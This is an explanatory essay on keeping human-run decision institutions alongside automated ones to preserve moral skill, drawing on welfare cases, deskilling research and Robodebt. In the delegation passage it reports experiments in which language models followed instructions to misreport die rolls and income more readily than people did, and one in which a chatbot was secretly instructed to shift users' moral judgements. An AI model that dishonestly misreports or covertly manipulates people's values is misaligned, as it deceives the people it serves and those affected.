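# Keeping human-run decision institutions alongside automated ones to maintain collective moral competence

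## The proposal and what moral competence means

Governments, courts, insurers, employers and lenders increasingly use software to make decisions that people used to make, such as who gets a benefit, who gets bail, and whose treatment an insurer will pay for. These automated decision systems may follow fixed rules or use a trained model, and they may issue the decision or only recommend one. Some philosophers and lawyers worry that, because people learn to judge hard cases by judging them, a society that hands over enough of these decisions may lose the ability to make them well, and with it the ability to tell whether the software makes them well. They propose deliberately keeping some decision-making institutions in human hands alongside the automated ones, even where software could do the work.

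South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (about US$23) a month to people with no other income. People apply online, and software checks their bank accounts. In an example from Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026), a woman dies and an unemployed relative collects the family's funeral contributions in a personal account. The relative applies for the grant after the burial and is refused because the account shows money coming in. Nobody asks what the money was for. In January 2025 the High Court ruled the regulations behind the automated bank check unconstitutional, according to allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant*. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026.

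An official reviewing the same application sees the same deposits and can ask about them. Once she hears about the funeral, she has to decide whether money the applicant handled for the family counts as the applicant's own, and what to do if a little was left over and spent on food. Bank statements can't answer these questions. She then has to write down a reason, which the applicant can dispute. She may get it wrong, perhaps because she is tired of hearing similar stories. But she has had to think about what hardship is, and she brings that thinking to the next application.

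A better program could decide the funeral case correctly. Its designers might add a question about one-off deposits, and current language models could read the answer. The wrongful refusal is bad, but the loss at issue is a different one, and it could occur even if the software got every such case right. If no one at the agency decided a claim for twenty years, there might be no one left who would notice that the rule about deposits had become unjust, or who would know how to write a better one.

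New Zealand has already made such an agency legally possible. On 29 May 2026 its Parliament passed a bill that lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power" under specified provisions, as quoted in B2B News' *AI-powered welfare reforms pushed to modernise MSD decision-making* (2026). The National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) gives the government's reasons as efficiency and consistency. The opposition Green Party replied in *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people’s survival* (2026) that case workers are there to weigh what a family needs this week. That is a party statement, and it does not address how the existing process treats people. Human judgement does not guarantee generosity. The ministry declined more than 88,000 applications for food grants in 2025, according to The Spinoff's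 *MSD told thousands food was ‘not an essential need’*, at a time when some hardship applications needed a manager's signature.

### The Australian proposal

The Australian National University's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence* gives the clearest short statement of the idea of keeping human institutions for the skill they preserve. It is the plan for a research project that the philosopher Seth Lazar directed with Claire Benn, Colin Klein, Jenny Davis and Toni Erskine. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the project with a $233,680 grant that ran from July 2021 to June 2024. The plan concerns morally loaded decisions, such as the one in the funeral case, which seriously affect someone and depend on values as well as on facts or fixed rules.

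Under the proposal, a society can keep its collective moral competence without humans making every moral decision. It needs pluralism in how it makes these decisions, which means avoiding excessive reliance on automated systems and keeping "enough human-operated systems to preserve moral capacity". The project team accepts that the benefits of automation may justify the loss of skill in some areas, while in others the danger may be serious enough to rule automation out.

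Automated systems could also ask people to decide a random sample of each kind of case. Several competing AI systems could share the work that one would otherwise do, so that people must use their own judgement in designing and choosing among them. And systems could give reasons for their verdicts, so that people could learn from those reasons or reject them.

The plan does not say how much is "enough" or settle what to count. Ten officials deciding claims full time and a thousand officials deciding one claim a month might produce similar totals but very different levels of skill. Even a high total would not protect every skill. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes how a narrow skill could disappear if one type of task always went to the machine first, even while people kept exercising judgement elsewhere, and offers no sure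 way to prevent this. The institutional proposal is still only a sketch of a few sentences, and the project's own research went in another direction. The paper listed on the *Templeton World Charity Foundation* page of MINT, the lab that led the grant, is about attention and online recommendation.

### Moral competence, and what makes it collective

Moral competence, or moral skill, is the ability to notice what matters morally in a case, weigh it, decide, and give reasons for the decision. The official with the funeral file needs all of these abilities. If she never wonders about the deposits, she cannot weigh them, however good her judgment is. And if she reaches a humane decision but cannot explain it, her colleagues cannot apply it to the next applicant, and the current applicant cannot contest it.

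*Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* (Schuster and Lazar, 2024), the paper from the Australian project, compares the noticing part of moral competence to a bicycle mechanic's skill. The mechanic sees worn gear teeth that will make the chain skip, where a novice sees interlocking metal. The mechanic learned to see them by practising against the standard of whether the bike rides well, and the tools in the shop shaped what there was to learn. Schuster and Lazar grant that standards for moral attention may be more contentious than standards for bicycles, but they think the difference is one of degree. Philosophers disagree about much else, including whether moral skill is the same as virtue and whether it is mostly deliberate or intuitive.

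The value of the whole proposal depends on one of these disputes, which is whether people can acquire moral judgement from books and seminars. If they could, a society could automate every welfare office and keep its moral competence in the universities. The Australian team calls the matter controversial, but expects that judging well takes sensitivity to the morally relevant features of a situation, and that a person is unlikely to have this without a lot of relevant experience.

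Collective moral competence is the ability of a society or an institution to make, criticise and revise moral decisions. "Collective" can refer to different things here, and competence in one sense does not guarantee competence in another.

Collective moral competence can simply mean how many people are skilled at moral judgment. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, expects that as people pass complex abilities to AI, those who still have them will become rare, until very few can tell when the systems make mistakes.

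Collective moral competence can also mean that people in every role that needs the skill have it. A country might keep excellent welfare judges while its claimants do not know how to object and its caseworkers merely pass on results. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) argues that capacity has to persist among the people whom decisions affect, among intermediaries such as caseworkers and lawyers, and in the public and professional communities that argue over standards. Yao stipulates an AI that executes every task flawlessly once someone has set its goals, then asks what people still need to be able to do. Yao's answer is that they need to set the goals, ask for and give reasons, contest results, refuse or rebuild the arrangement, and take part in the practice where people learn to do these things. Yao distinguishes the loss of these capacities from ordinary deskilling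 because the loss can happen while specialists keep their skill and a formal right of appeal still exists.

Finally, moral competence can mean that an institution's procedures let people's moral judgement affect what it does. In *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, De Haan (2022) counts an organisation as morally competent if it can grasp the moral reasons that bear on its actions, relate them to the evidence it has, and control what it does accordingly. All three abilities depend on what members can do in their roles, so a reorganisation can remove any of them without making the members less decent. A new rule may keep moral considerations off the agenda, front-line staff may lose the means to report what they see to decision-makers, or the unit that understands the moral problem may have no authority to act on it.

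Australian aged care is a strong example. From November 2025, human assessors collected information about older people's needs, and a mandatory tool then set the level of funding. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes people who asked for reassessment because their health had worsened and were given less support, a result the assessors had no power to override.

De Haan sets a high bar for incapacity. A law firm that never settles a case can still settle one, and a company whose greedy culture discourages moral objections can still hear them, so people can rightly blame it. The philosopher Frank Hindriks also requires moral policies that members accept and apply. De Haan's threshold makes sense as a test for blame, but it is far too low as a goal for a public agency, because an agency that could listen to its caseworkers but never does would meet it.

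Keeping human-run processes increases the number of skilled people more or less directly. It helps the spread of skill only if the right people do the work, and it improves procedure only if lessons from the human-run processes can change the automated ones.

### Moral deskilling

The term "deskilling" comes from the study of industrial work. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the usual reference, describes how machinists' skills lost their value when factories adopted automated machine tools. The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the idea to morals in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), starting with soldiers, and in 2015 she extended it to new media and social robots. Moral deskilling is the loss of moral competence, or the failure to acquire it, because people no longer have occasions to practise it.

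Vallor's argument starts from Aristotle. People become honest by telling the truth repeatedly, at first under the guidance of someone who already does it well, until they can judge whom to tell, when and how much. This kind of skill is not enough for virtue, since someone may know the right thing and not do it, but no one becomes reliably good without it. Soldiers learn restraint by making decisions about force, so they no longer learn it if machines make those decisions. This conclusion follows even on the most optimistic forecasts, which Vallor grants for argument's sake, that machines will choose targets more justly than humans do. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) borrows the phrase "moral holidays" for the attraction of leaving such decisions to machines, and adds the worry that people may be unable to come back from the holiday because their moral skills have wasted away.

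Vallor's argument is philosophical and includes no measurements of soldiers. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual and narrative reviews still dominate the literature on moral deskilling. Vallor treats whether a given technology deskills anyone as an empirical question whose answer depends on how people use it. The debate over industrial deskilling also gives some reason for caution. Scholars came to use the concept less because computers seemed to raise skill as often as they lowered it, freeing office workers from filing and copying for more demanding tasks.

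Moral skill might rise in the same way. Vallor imagines systems that point out morally important features of a battlefield to soldiers, or show them how their decisions compare with norms of honour and restraint. She later became more doubtful. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* warns that automation eventually opened new fields for human expertise in the past, but that present technical, political and economic conditions may break this pattern.

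She tentatively prefers that armies use automated methods only where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and that they leave people ample opportunity to exercise their own judgement elsewhere. The later Australian proposal is similar.

### Ironies of automation and automation bias

Vallor explains why practice matters. Most writers who discuss what happens to people left in charge of a machine that does their old job cite *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied process plants and flight decks.

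Designers automate a plant partly because they consider operators unreliable. They then leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, mainly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation because something unusual has gone wrong, but operators who mostly monitor get less practice. Physical skills and knowledge of the plant both deteriorate without use. People best recall the knowledge they use often, and they develop knowledge of the plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

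People also monitor automated systems poorly, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Managers may require a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it. Bainbridge therefore calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

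Bainbridge's evidence concerns control skills and fault-finding, not moral judgement, so it applies only partly to a benefits office. Her operators also had seconds or minutes to act, whereas a caseworker often has days, and she observes that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The points about memory and inherited skill apply more easily. An agency that automates its claims this year still employs people who remember deciding them, and may look safe for as long as they stay.

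Automation bias is a separate problem from deskilling, though writers often conflate them. It is the tendency to follow a system's advice when the advice is wrong, and to miss what the system fails to flag. A caseworker with thirty years' experience can show it on the first day with new software. A deskilled caseworker may distrust the software and still be unable to judge a case any better without it.

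Unexplained AI verdicts and people's readiness to defer to them reinforce each other, and together they cause people to lose practice even at cases they still nominally handle. The Australian team imagines a high court that issues rulings without opinions, produced by an AI that cannot explain its reasoning. Lawyers would stop thinking through the reasons for a judgment and instead study how to predict the next one, and their skill in jurisprudence would decline.

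### Deciding a case and reviewing one

In a human-operated process, people examine the case, decide it and answer for the decision. In human review, a person checks what an automated system has decided or recommended, before or after the decision takes effect. A person's name appears on the file in both, and officials who promise "human involvement" may mean either.

People can be involved in a process without making the decisions. The aged-care assessors met the applicants, but the tool determined the outcome. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a system that gives staff a larger role, described in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. A machine-learning model helps select which benefit claims to review, and staff make every decision on those claims. The staff are deciding real cases, but the model shapes their experience because they disproportionately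 see claims it flagged as suspicious.

Reviewing a decision exercises less of the skill than making it does. Vallor points out that approving or vetoing a weapon's choice of target calls for a much narrower set of abilities than choosing the target, and that some systems already in use in 2013 gave the operator a fraction of a second to object. She also argues that to deserve the power to overrule a decision, a supervisor must have become expert at making similar decisions, through repeated practice and correction from people who already knew how. If the only jobs left are reviewing jobs, nobody gets that practice. But a reviewer who reads the whole file and reaches a view before seeing the system's answer has, for that one case, done what the official in the funeral example did.

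## Finding out whether people lose judgement when a system decides

Whether a society should keep people deciding cases depends partly on whether they get worse at it when a system decides for them. The direct way to find out is to take the system away and measure how well people do the task without it. Researchers have done this for arithmetic, reading and finding growths in the bowel, but in experiments on moral judgement they have mostly tested whether a machine can sway people.

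### What people can do once the system is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials, each about fifteen minutes long, with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through fifteen fraction problems, and about half of them, chosen at random, had the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve. The researchers had given the chatbot each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. People who had been given the chatbot solved 57 percent of these, compared with 73 percent for those who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more of them, 20 percent compared with 11 percent. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and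 colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

That sixteen-point gap is probably an overestimate. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and someone who cannot do fractions will miss that minimum score alone but reach it with a chatbot. They dropped 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 who had the AI. This removed the weakest members from the control group but left most of them in the AI group.

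To address this problem, Liu and colleagues ran a second trial with 667 people. They screened everyone with a short unaided test at the start and gave the control group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, so that both groups lost something before the last three problems. The gap shrank to six points (71 percent against 77), and the difference in skipping (10 percent against 7) was small enough to be due to chance. A third trial used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. The gap was wider, at 13 points (76 percent against 89), but only 201 people took part. The six-point figure deserves the most weight because it comes from the largest and best-controlled trial.

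How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered. In the second trial, 61 percent of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they went on to solve 65 percent of the final problems. The 27 percent who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. These results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are not, because people chose for themselves how to use the chatbot. The 37 people who ignored it solved 89 percent, more than any other group. Having a chatbot they didn't use is unlikely to have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, in a way that three easy screening problems failed to pick up.

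Ten minutes with a chatbot is too short a time for people to forget fractions, so the effect needs another explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and more tiresome than before, and that people who never struggle with a problem never learn what they can manage. The difference may also be due to practice, since the control group had just worked through eleven problems, with a correction after each mistake, and the people who copied answers had not. If so, the people who copied missed some learning but didn't lose any skill they already had. Missed learning still matters to the larger argument, because moral deskilling includes failing to acquire a skill, but it is a different problem from decay and would mainly affect beginners.

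Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 Polish doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the doctors' four clinics installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The clinics were part of a larger trial in which the software ran only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before installation, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648 unaided examinations, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

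All four clinics got the software within three weeks of one another, and the researchers had no comparison clinic without it. Anything else that changed that winter could therefore have lowered the figure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists the season, longer trends and a changing mix of patients as explanations not ruled out. The later patients were typically three years younger, which should mean fewer adenomas, but more of them were men, which should mean more. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but for more than a third of the patients they did not know the reason for the examination. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same.

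The closest thing to a replication found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3 percent before, 26.7 percent with the software and 27.2 percent after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with the software, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. The remaining gain almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination.

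The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by the time of the last measurement, while the Polish doctors still had it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be real but temporary. They point to eye-tracking research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when software was marking polyps, and a doctor could easily carry that habit into an unaided examination the next morning. The experienced doctors in their own study found no more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, so a modest change in that group would be hard to detect.

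Which account is right matters a great deal to an institution. If the doctors had merely stopped looking so carefully, a few weeks without the software might restore their attention, and a hospital could arrange that when it needed to. But if they had lost a skill that takes years to rebuild, the hospital couldn't restore it on short notice.

The evidence from office work is less reassuring. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm whose staff had for years let software handle fixed assets, the buildings and equipment whose value a company writes down over time. When the firm withdrew the software, the accountants found that they no longer understood the work well enough to do it properly. The researchers describe a loop in which people who rely on the software pay less attention to what it does, let their own knowledge lapse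 and stop checking the results, which makes them rely on it more. Staff and managers may not notice, because the accounts still come out right. This is a case study of one firm with no before-and-after test of skill, so it cannot show how much skill the accountants lost. But it covers years of work, whereas Liu and colleagues' study covered minutes and the colonoscopy study covered months. It also fits Bainbridge's old worry about operators who must take over a plant they have only watched.

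All these tasks have answers that someone can check. A fraction is right or wrong, a laboratory can examine a growth, and an auditor can go through the ledger. An official who decides whether funeral contributions count as income has no similar way to check the answer, which may be one reason why research on moral judgement took a different approach.

### Advice, pressure and delegation

People follow moral advice from chatbots quite readily, and giving reasons seems to make surprisingly little difference. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Each person first read a short piece of advice for or against pushing. Among those who read an argued recommendation from ChatGPT, 70 percent approved of pushing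 if the advice favoured it and 27 percent if the advice opposed it. When the researchers removed the argument, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. Advice they attributed to an unnamed "moral advisor" worked about equally well, with or without an argument.

Krügel and colleagues think people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma. Their May 2023 experiment used answers that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, soon after its release. By the time they wrote the paper, ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and declined to take a side. That limits how far the figures apply to today's chatbots, but the experiment tested people, and there is little reason to think people have changed as fast.

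*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. In the first study, 189 people in Britain read advice written by GPT-4o and attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate. People shifted toward whatever the advice recommended. They rated the philosopher as more trustworthy than ChatGPT but followed his advice no more often.

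In the second study, 490 people talked to a chatbot before it advised them on either the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be useless. When asked what to do about teammates who do too little work on a group project, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated this chatbot much worse than the competent version, but its advice on the dilemma influenced them just as much.

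The third study, with 663 people, comes closest to testing whether people used their own judgement. A person exercises some moral skill when she changes her mind because she sees the force of a reason, but not when she changes it because the machine said so. This time the chatbot always recommended the selfish option. Some people got plausible reasons, some got only the recommendation and a restatement of the problem, and some got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated at $200. The recommendation without reasons shifted answers about 7 points toward selfishness on a 100-point scale, and plausible reasons shifted them no further. Absurd reasons shifted answers about 7 points away from selfishness.

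Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice looks good enough and, if it does, defer to it. The result for the bare recommendation is open to doubt, because the restatement for the laptop ended by mentioning the $300 offer, which may have worked as a reason without looking like one. Still, people noticed when the reasons were crazy, so they had not stopped thinking.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a different result. In it, 165 people in Russia answered eighteen trolley-type dilemmas. Some answered alone. Others first heard answers that most people would reject, either from six actors on a video call or from a robotic voice that they believed was an AI. In one version, the voice also gave a sentence or two of philosophical justification. The voice swayed people about as much as the six actors did when it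 justified its answers, and less when it did not.

This result can be reconciled with the other two experiments if people only check that advice looks good enough. They would then accept an unexplained recommendation to take $300 for a laptop, but would need a reason to accept one that sounds wrong. That explanation is speculative, and the result itself is shaky because Venerina and colleagues describe their measure of conformity in two incompatible ways. In one place it is the share of answers that matched the AI or the group, and in another it is the distance from the answers of people whom nobody had influenced, with a smaller distance counting as more conformity. The finding about the actors is clearer. In the group that heard the actors, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from what people wrote privately on their forms, against less than 3 percent in the groups that heard the AI.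 People seem to have humoured the actors out loud while keeping their own opinion, and to have felt no need to do the same with the AI.

In one study, a chatbot's influence on moral judgements lasted at least two weeks, though the effects described above might wear off sooner. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, for instance a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their rating, and four with one that avoided morality. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was high and for strictness when it was low. High ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings rose from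 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the other four acts barely changed, and people found the two chatbots equally convincing.

Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people give them a second time, and the chatbot always pushed toward the middle, so this drift could explain the change. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses rule this out. The sample is small, only 26 people had any low ratings to raise, and judgements about how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently. Even if the effect holds up in larger groups, someone who now thinks slightly less badly of nepotism may still judge as skilfully as before, just as people can when a friend or a novel changes their views.

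Delegation can also make people less honest. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran thirteen experiments in which people could earn more by lying about a die roll or their income in a tax game. According to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, about 5 percent were dishonest when they reported the die roll themselves. When they handed the reporting to a machine and only told it how far to prioritise profit over honesty, dishonesty reached 88 percent. One participant told the AI to do what it thought right, and added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

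That participant must have understood what honesty required, or they would have had no reason to be coy. They could still see the moral issue, but delegating to the machine let them avoid acting on it. Language models also carried out plain instructions to cheat much more often than people did, so delegating to them removed a human assistant who might have refused. Specific prohibitions, such as an instruction never to misreport income, restrained the models best. These findings concern how people shed responsibility. An agency that sets its software a savings target and leaves the software to decide what to refuse should take them seriously, whatever it believes about deskilling.

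The moral experiments show that people take advice from machines, that the effect can last two weeks, and that some people will let a machine do what they would be ashamed to do themselves. It is reasonable to infer moral deskilling from these results, but the inference depends on Vallor's argument about practice. Krügel, Landes, Venerina, Teng, Köbis and their colleagues measured people's answers or conduct under a machine's influence, or the opinions that remained afterwards. They did not test how well the same people could judge a new case alone.

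### A model in which cooperative people become rarer

A society could also lose something of moral importance without any individual's values changing, if the mix of people changes. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this might happen.

People in the model meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. With the paper's illustrative numbers, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Some people are selfish and care only about these payoffs, so they always defect. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get an extra 3 from enjoying mutual cooperation, for a total of 6. Players can't see each other's type.

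Suppose first that there is no AI, and that a conditional cooperator thinks the other player will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating is worth 6*p* to her, and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1. Cooperating is at least as good only if 6*p* ≥ 4*p* + 1, so *p* has to be at least one half. Since only conditional cooperators ever cooperate, they must make up at least half the population before any of them will risk it. If they make up 40 percent, everyone defects and gets 1, even though the conditional cooperators would prefer to cooperate with each other.

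People can now send AI agents to play for them, and each side can see which agent the other has chosen. One kind of agent leaves its user free to cooperate or defect. The other, which Ao and Wu call moral AI, is moral only in the sense that it cannot defect. If a conditional cooperator is the first to use moral AI, another conditional cooperator can see that she cannot cheat him, so he cooperates and she gets 6. A selfish person defects, and she gets 0. If conditional cooperators are a share *x* of the population, she gets 6*x* on average, compared with the 1 she would get if everyone defected. She therefore does better with moral AI when *x* is above one sixth. This makes cooperation possible with far fewer conditional cooperators than were needed before.

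The same commitment makes its users easy to exploit. When conditional cooperators make up 40 percent of the population in the model, seven in ten of them use the moral AI. Their material payoffs, which leave out the enjoyment, then average about 1.3 across all conditional cooperators, compared with about 2.1 for selfish people. Both types do better than the 1 they earned without the AI, but selfish people gain far more. Ao and Wu assume, as evolutionary game theory usually does, that the type with the higher material payoff becomes more common over time. Conditional cooperators therefore decline from 40 percent toward one sixth of the population, and use of the moral AI falls toward zero. Without the AI, they would have stayed at 40 percent because both types earned the same.

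Making the AI harder to recognise weakens the effect. If people can see the other side's choice only half the time, the decline stops at one third. But if the moral AI is slightly unreliable and occasionally lets its user defect, it stays attractive a little longer and the decline goes a little further.

A more important assumption is that people must play against whomever they meet. Ao and Wu also consider a version in which either side can refuse after seeing the other's agent, and both then take a fallback payoff of less than 3. Everyone may then end up using the moral AI and refusing to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people go along with it because they can no longer find partners if they use an unconstrained agent. Both types earn 3, and conditional cooperators' share of the population stops falling. But the same rules also permit outcomes in which selfish people keep their advantage.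 If the fallback is worse than mutual defection, some of these outcomes occur even where conditional cooperators are already below one sixth of the population.

The model is about willingness to cooperate, and a willing official can still judge a hard case badly. Ao and Wu assume its selection step without data, and they do not indicate whether the change would take ten years or three hundred. The model does expose a gap in any research that tests only individuals. A researcher could test the same hundred people every year, find their judgement unimpaired, and miss that people like them were becoming scarce in the population.

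### Testing moral judgement before and after

Researchers still need to measure people's unaided moral judgement before and after they work with a decision system for a long time. There is little published research on AI and thinking to build on. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* counts 584 empirical papers on such harms, but only 21 are about AI, and most of these rely on self-report. The database searches ended in August 2025, so the count misses the newest experiments. Self-report is especially unreliable here because a caseworker cannot report what she has stopped noticing. The accountants, too, did not know what they had lost until the software was gone.

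A better study could make use of the gradual way large agencies usually automate. Suppose a benefits agency plans to install a system in forty offices over two years. If it draws lots for the order, the offices still waiting provide the comparison that the Polish clinics lacked, because a hard winter or a change in the law affects all the offices. Before the first installation, all the caseworkers decide a set of test files alone and write down their reasons. They repeat this after six months, a year and two years, with the system off and new files of similar difficulty.

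Some of the files should contain a morally important fact that no form covers, like the funeral contributions in the South African case. Before looking at a caseworker's decision, researchers would record whether she asked about that fact. She can reach an acceptable decision without noticing the fact, so judging only the decision would miss the part of moral competence that consists of noticing what matters.

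Scoring the decisions is the hard part of the study. A panel of senior agency officials and claimants' representatives could read them without knowing when or where a caseworker wrote each one. The readers would judge whether the caseworker dealt with the relevant considerations in the file and whether an applicant could answer her reasons, but they would not have to agree on the right outcome. If they cannot agree on those two questions, the study has no measure and should stop. Scoring decisions by agreement with the system would count deference as skill. Scoring them by agreement with senior officials alone would be little better, because people who trained in the same offices may overlook the same things.

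The study also has to distinguish lost skill from automation bias, lack of effort and temporary habit. On a second set of files, caseworkers would see wrong recommendations. Someone who follows them but decides the unaided files as well as before has automation bias and has not lost skill. Many participants in the trials by Liu and colleagues skipped problems, so the researchers should also test for effort. They could tell a random half of the caseworkers that a colleague will read their reasons and discuss them. If that half's scores recover, the others had mostly stopped trying. Some offices could also return to deciding real claims by hand for a month before the last test. A quick recovery would suggest a temporary habit, as Pedersen and colleagues suspect in colonoscopy, while a slow one would suggest a more serious loss.

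A recruit who joins an office after the system arrives has no earlier skill to lose, so the researchers cannot use a before-and-after comparison for her. They would have to compare her with recruits at the same career stage in offices that still decide claims by hand. Recruits matter more to the long-run argument than veterans, who will retire whether or not the agency automates.

Such a study would have to be large. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 examinations in each phase for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 35 percent. Seventy caseworkers with ten files each would produce about that many decisions, but decisions by the same person or within the same office resemble each other, so the agency would need many more. Two years would also be too short to show what happens once everyone who remembers deciding claims has left. To learn that, the agency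 would have to keep people deciding claims in some of its offices for comparison, which is a small version of what the Australian team proposed.

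## Recognising institutions that relied too much on automated decisions

Agencies have automated decisions without waiting for such a study. Some of their systems failed so badly that inquiries, auditors and courts had to investigate, and the findings show who could still judge the cases and what happened to their objections. Four failures, in Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and Britain, left unusually full records. The software in these cases mostly matched records, applied simple rules or kept accounts, and none of it involved a language model.

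### Robodebt

Australians on benefits must report what they earn each fortnight, because the law reduces their payment for any fortnight they earn too much. For years the Department of Human Services compared these reports with the yearly figures that employers gave the tax office. For the largest discrepancies, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, made the employer supply pay details. Officers did this for about 20,000 files a year, according to the overview of the later royal commission, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

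The department fully launched Robodebt in September 2016, removing the officer from the process. If a recipient did not explain the discrepancy online, software averaged the yearly income over the fortnights of the employment period, which was often the whole tax year. Suppose a man earns $13,000 from July to December, loses his job, and claims benefits until June. The software spreads his wages over 26 fortnights and treats him as having earned $500 a fortnight while he was unemployed, so he gets a debt notice even though he owes nothing.

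The department went from reviewing 20,000 files a year to sending out 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had used income averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online process. Many had never seen the letter, because the department wrote to old addresses about jobs from years before. Others logged on and confirmed their yearly income, as the letter instructed, without any warning that the software would average it.

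Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but nobody worked out how many. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion in debts, because averaging alone could not prove that anyone owed anything.

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the law required income to be counted in the fortnight it was earned and that averaging might not comply. The proposal that went to cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging. By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many false debts, and the main federation of welfare charities had written to the minister explaining how averaging produced them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and reported in April that the debts were accurate on the available information,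 and ministers cited the report against their critics from then on.

Two recipients sued in the Federal Court in 2019, which finally forced the government to act. That September the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. On 19 November, three years after the full launch and about five years after the first legal warning, the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

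### What the tribunal ruled, and what the department did

Robodebt is a rare case in which competence can be separated from authority, because people outside the department were judging the same debts the whole time. A recipient could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to decide the case afresh. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), by the judge who later led the tribunal, reports that 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 questioned averaging as a basis for a debt and around 114 accepted it in the circumstances, a ratio of about four to one. The count extends past the end of the scheme, so it doesn't show how many rulings the department had received by any given date, but some of the clearest came early.

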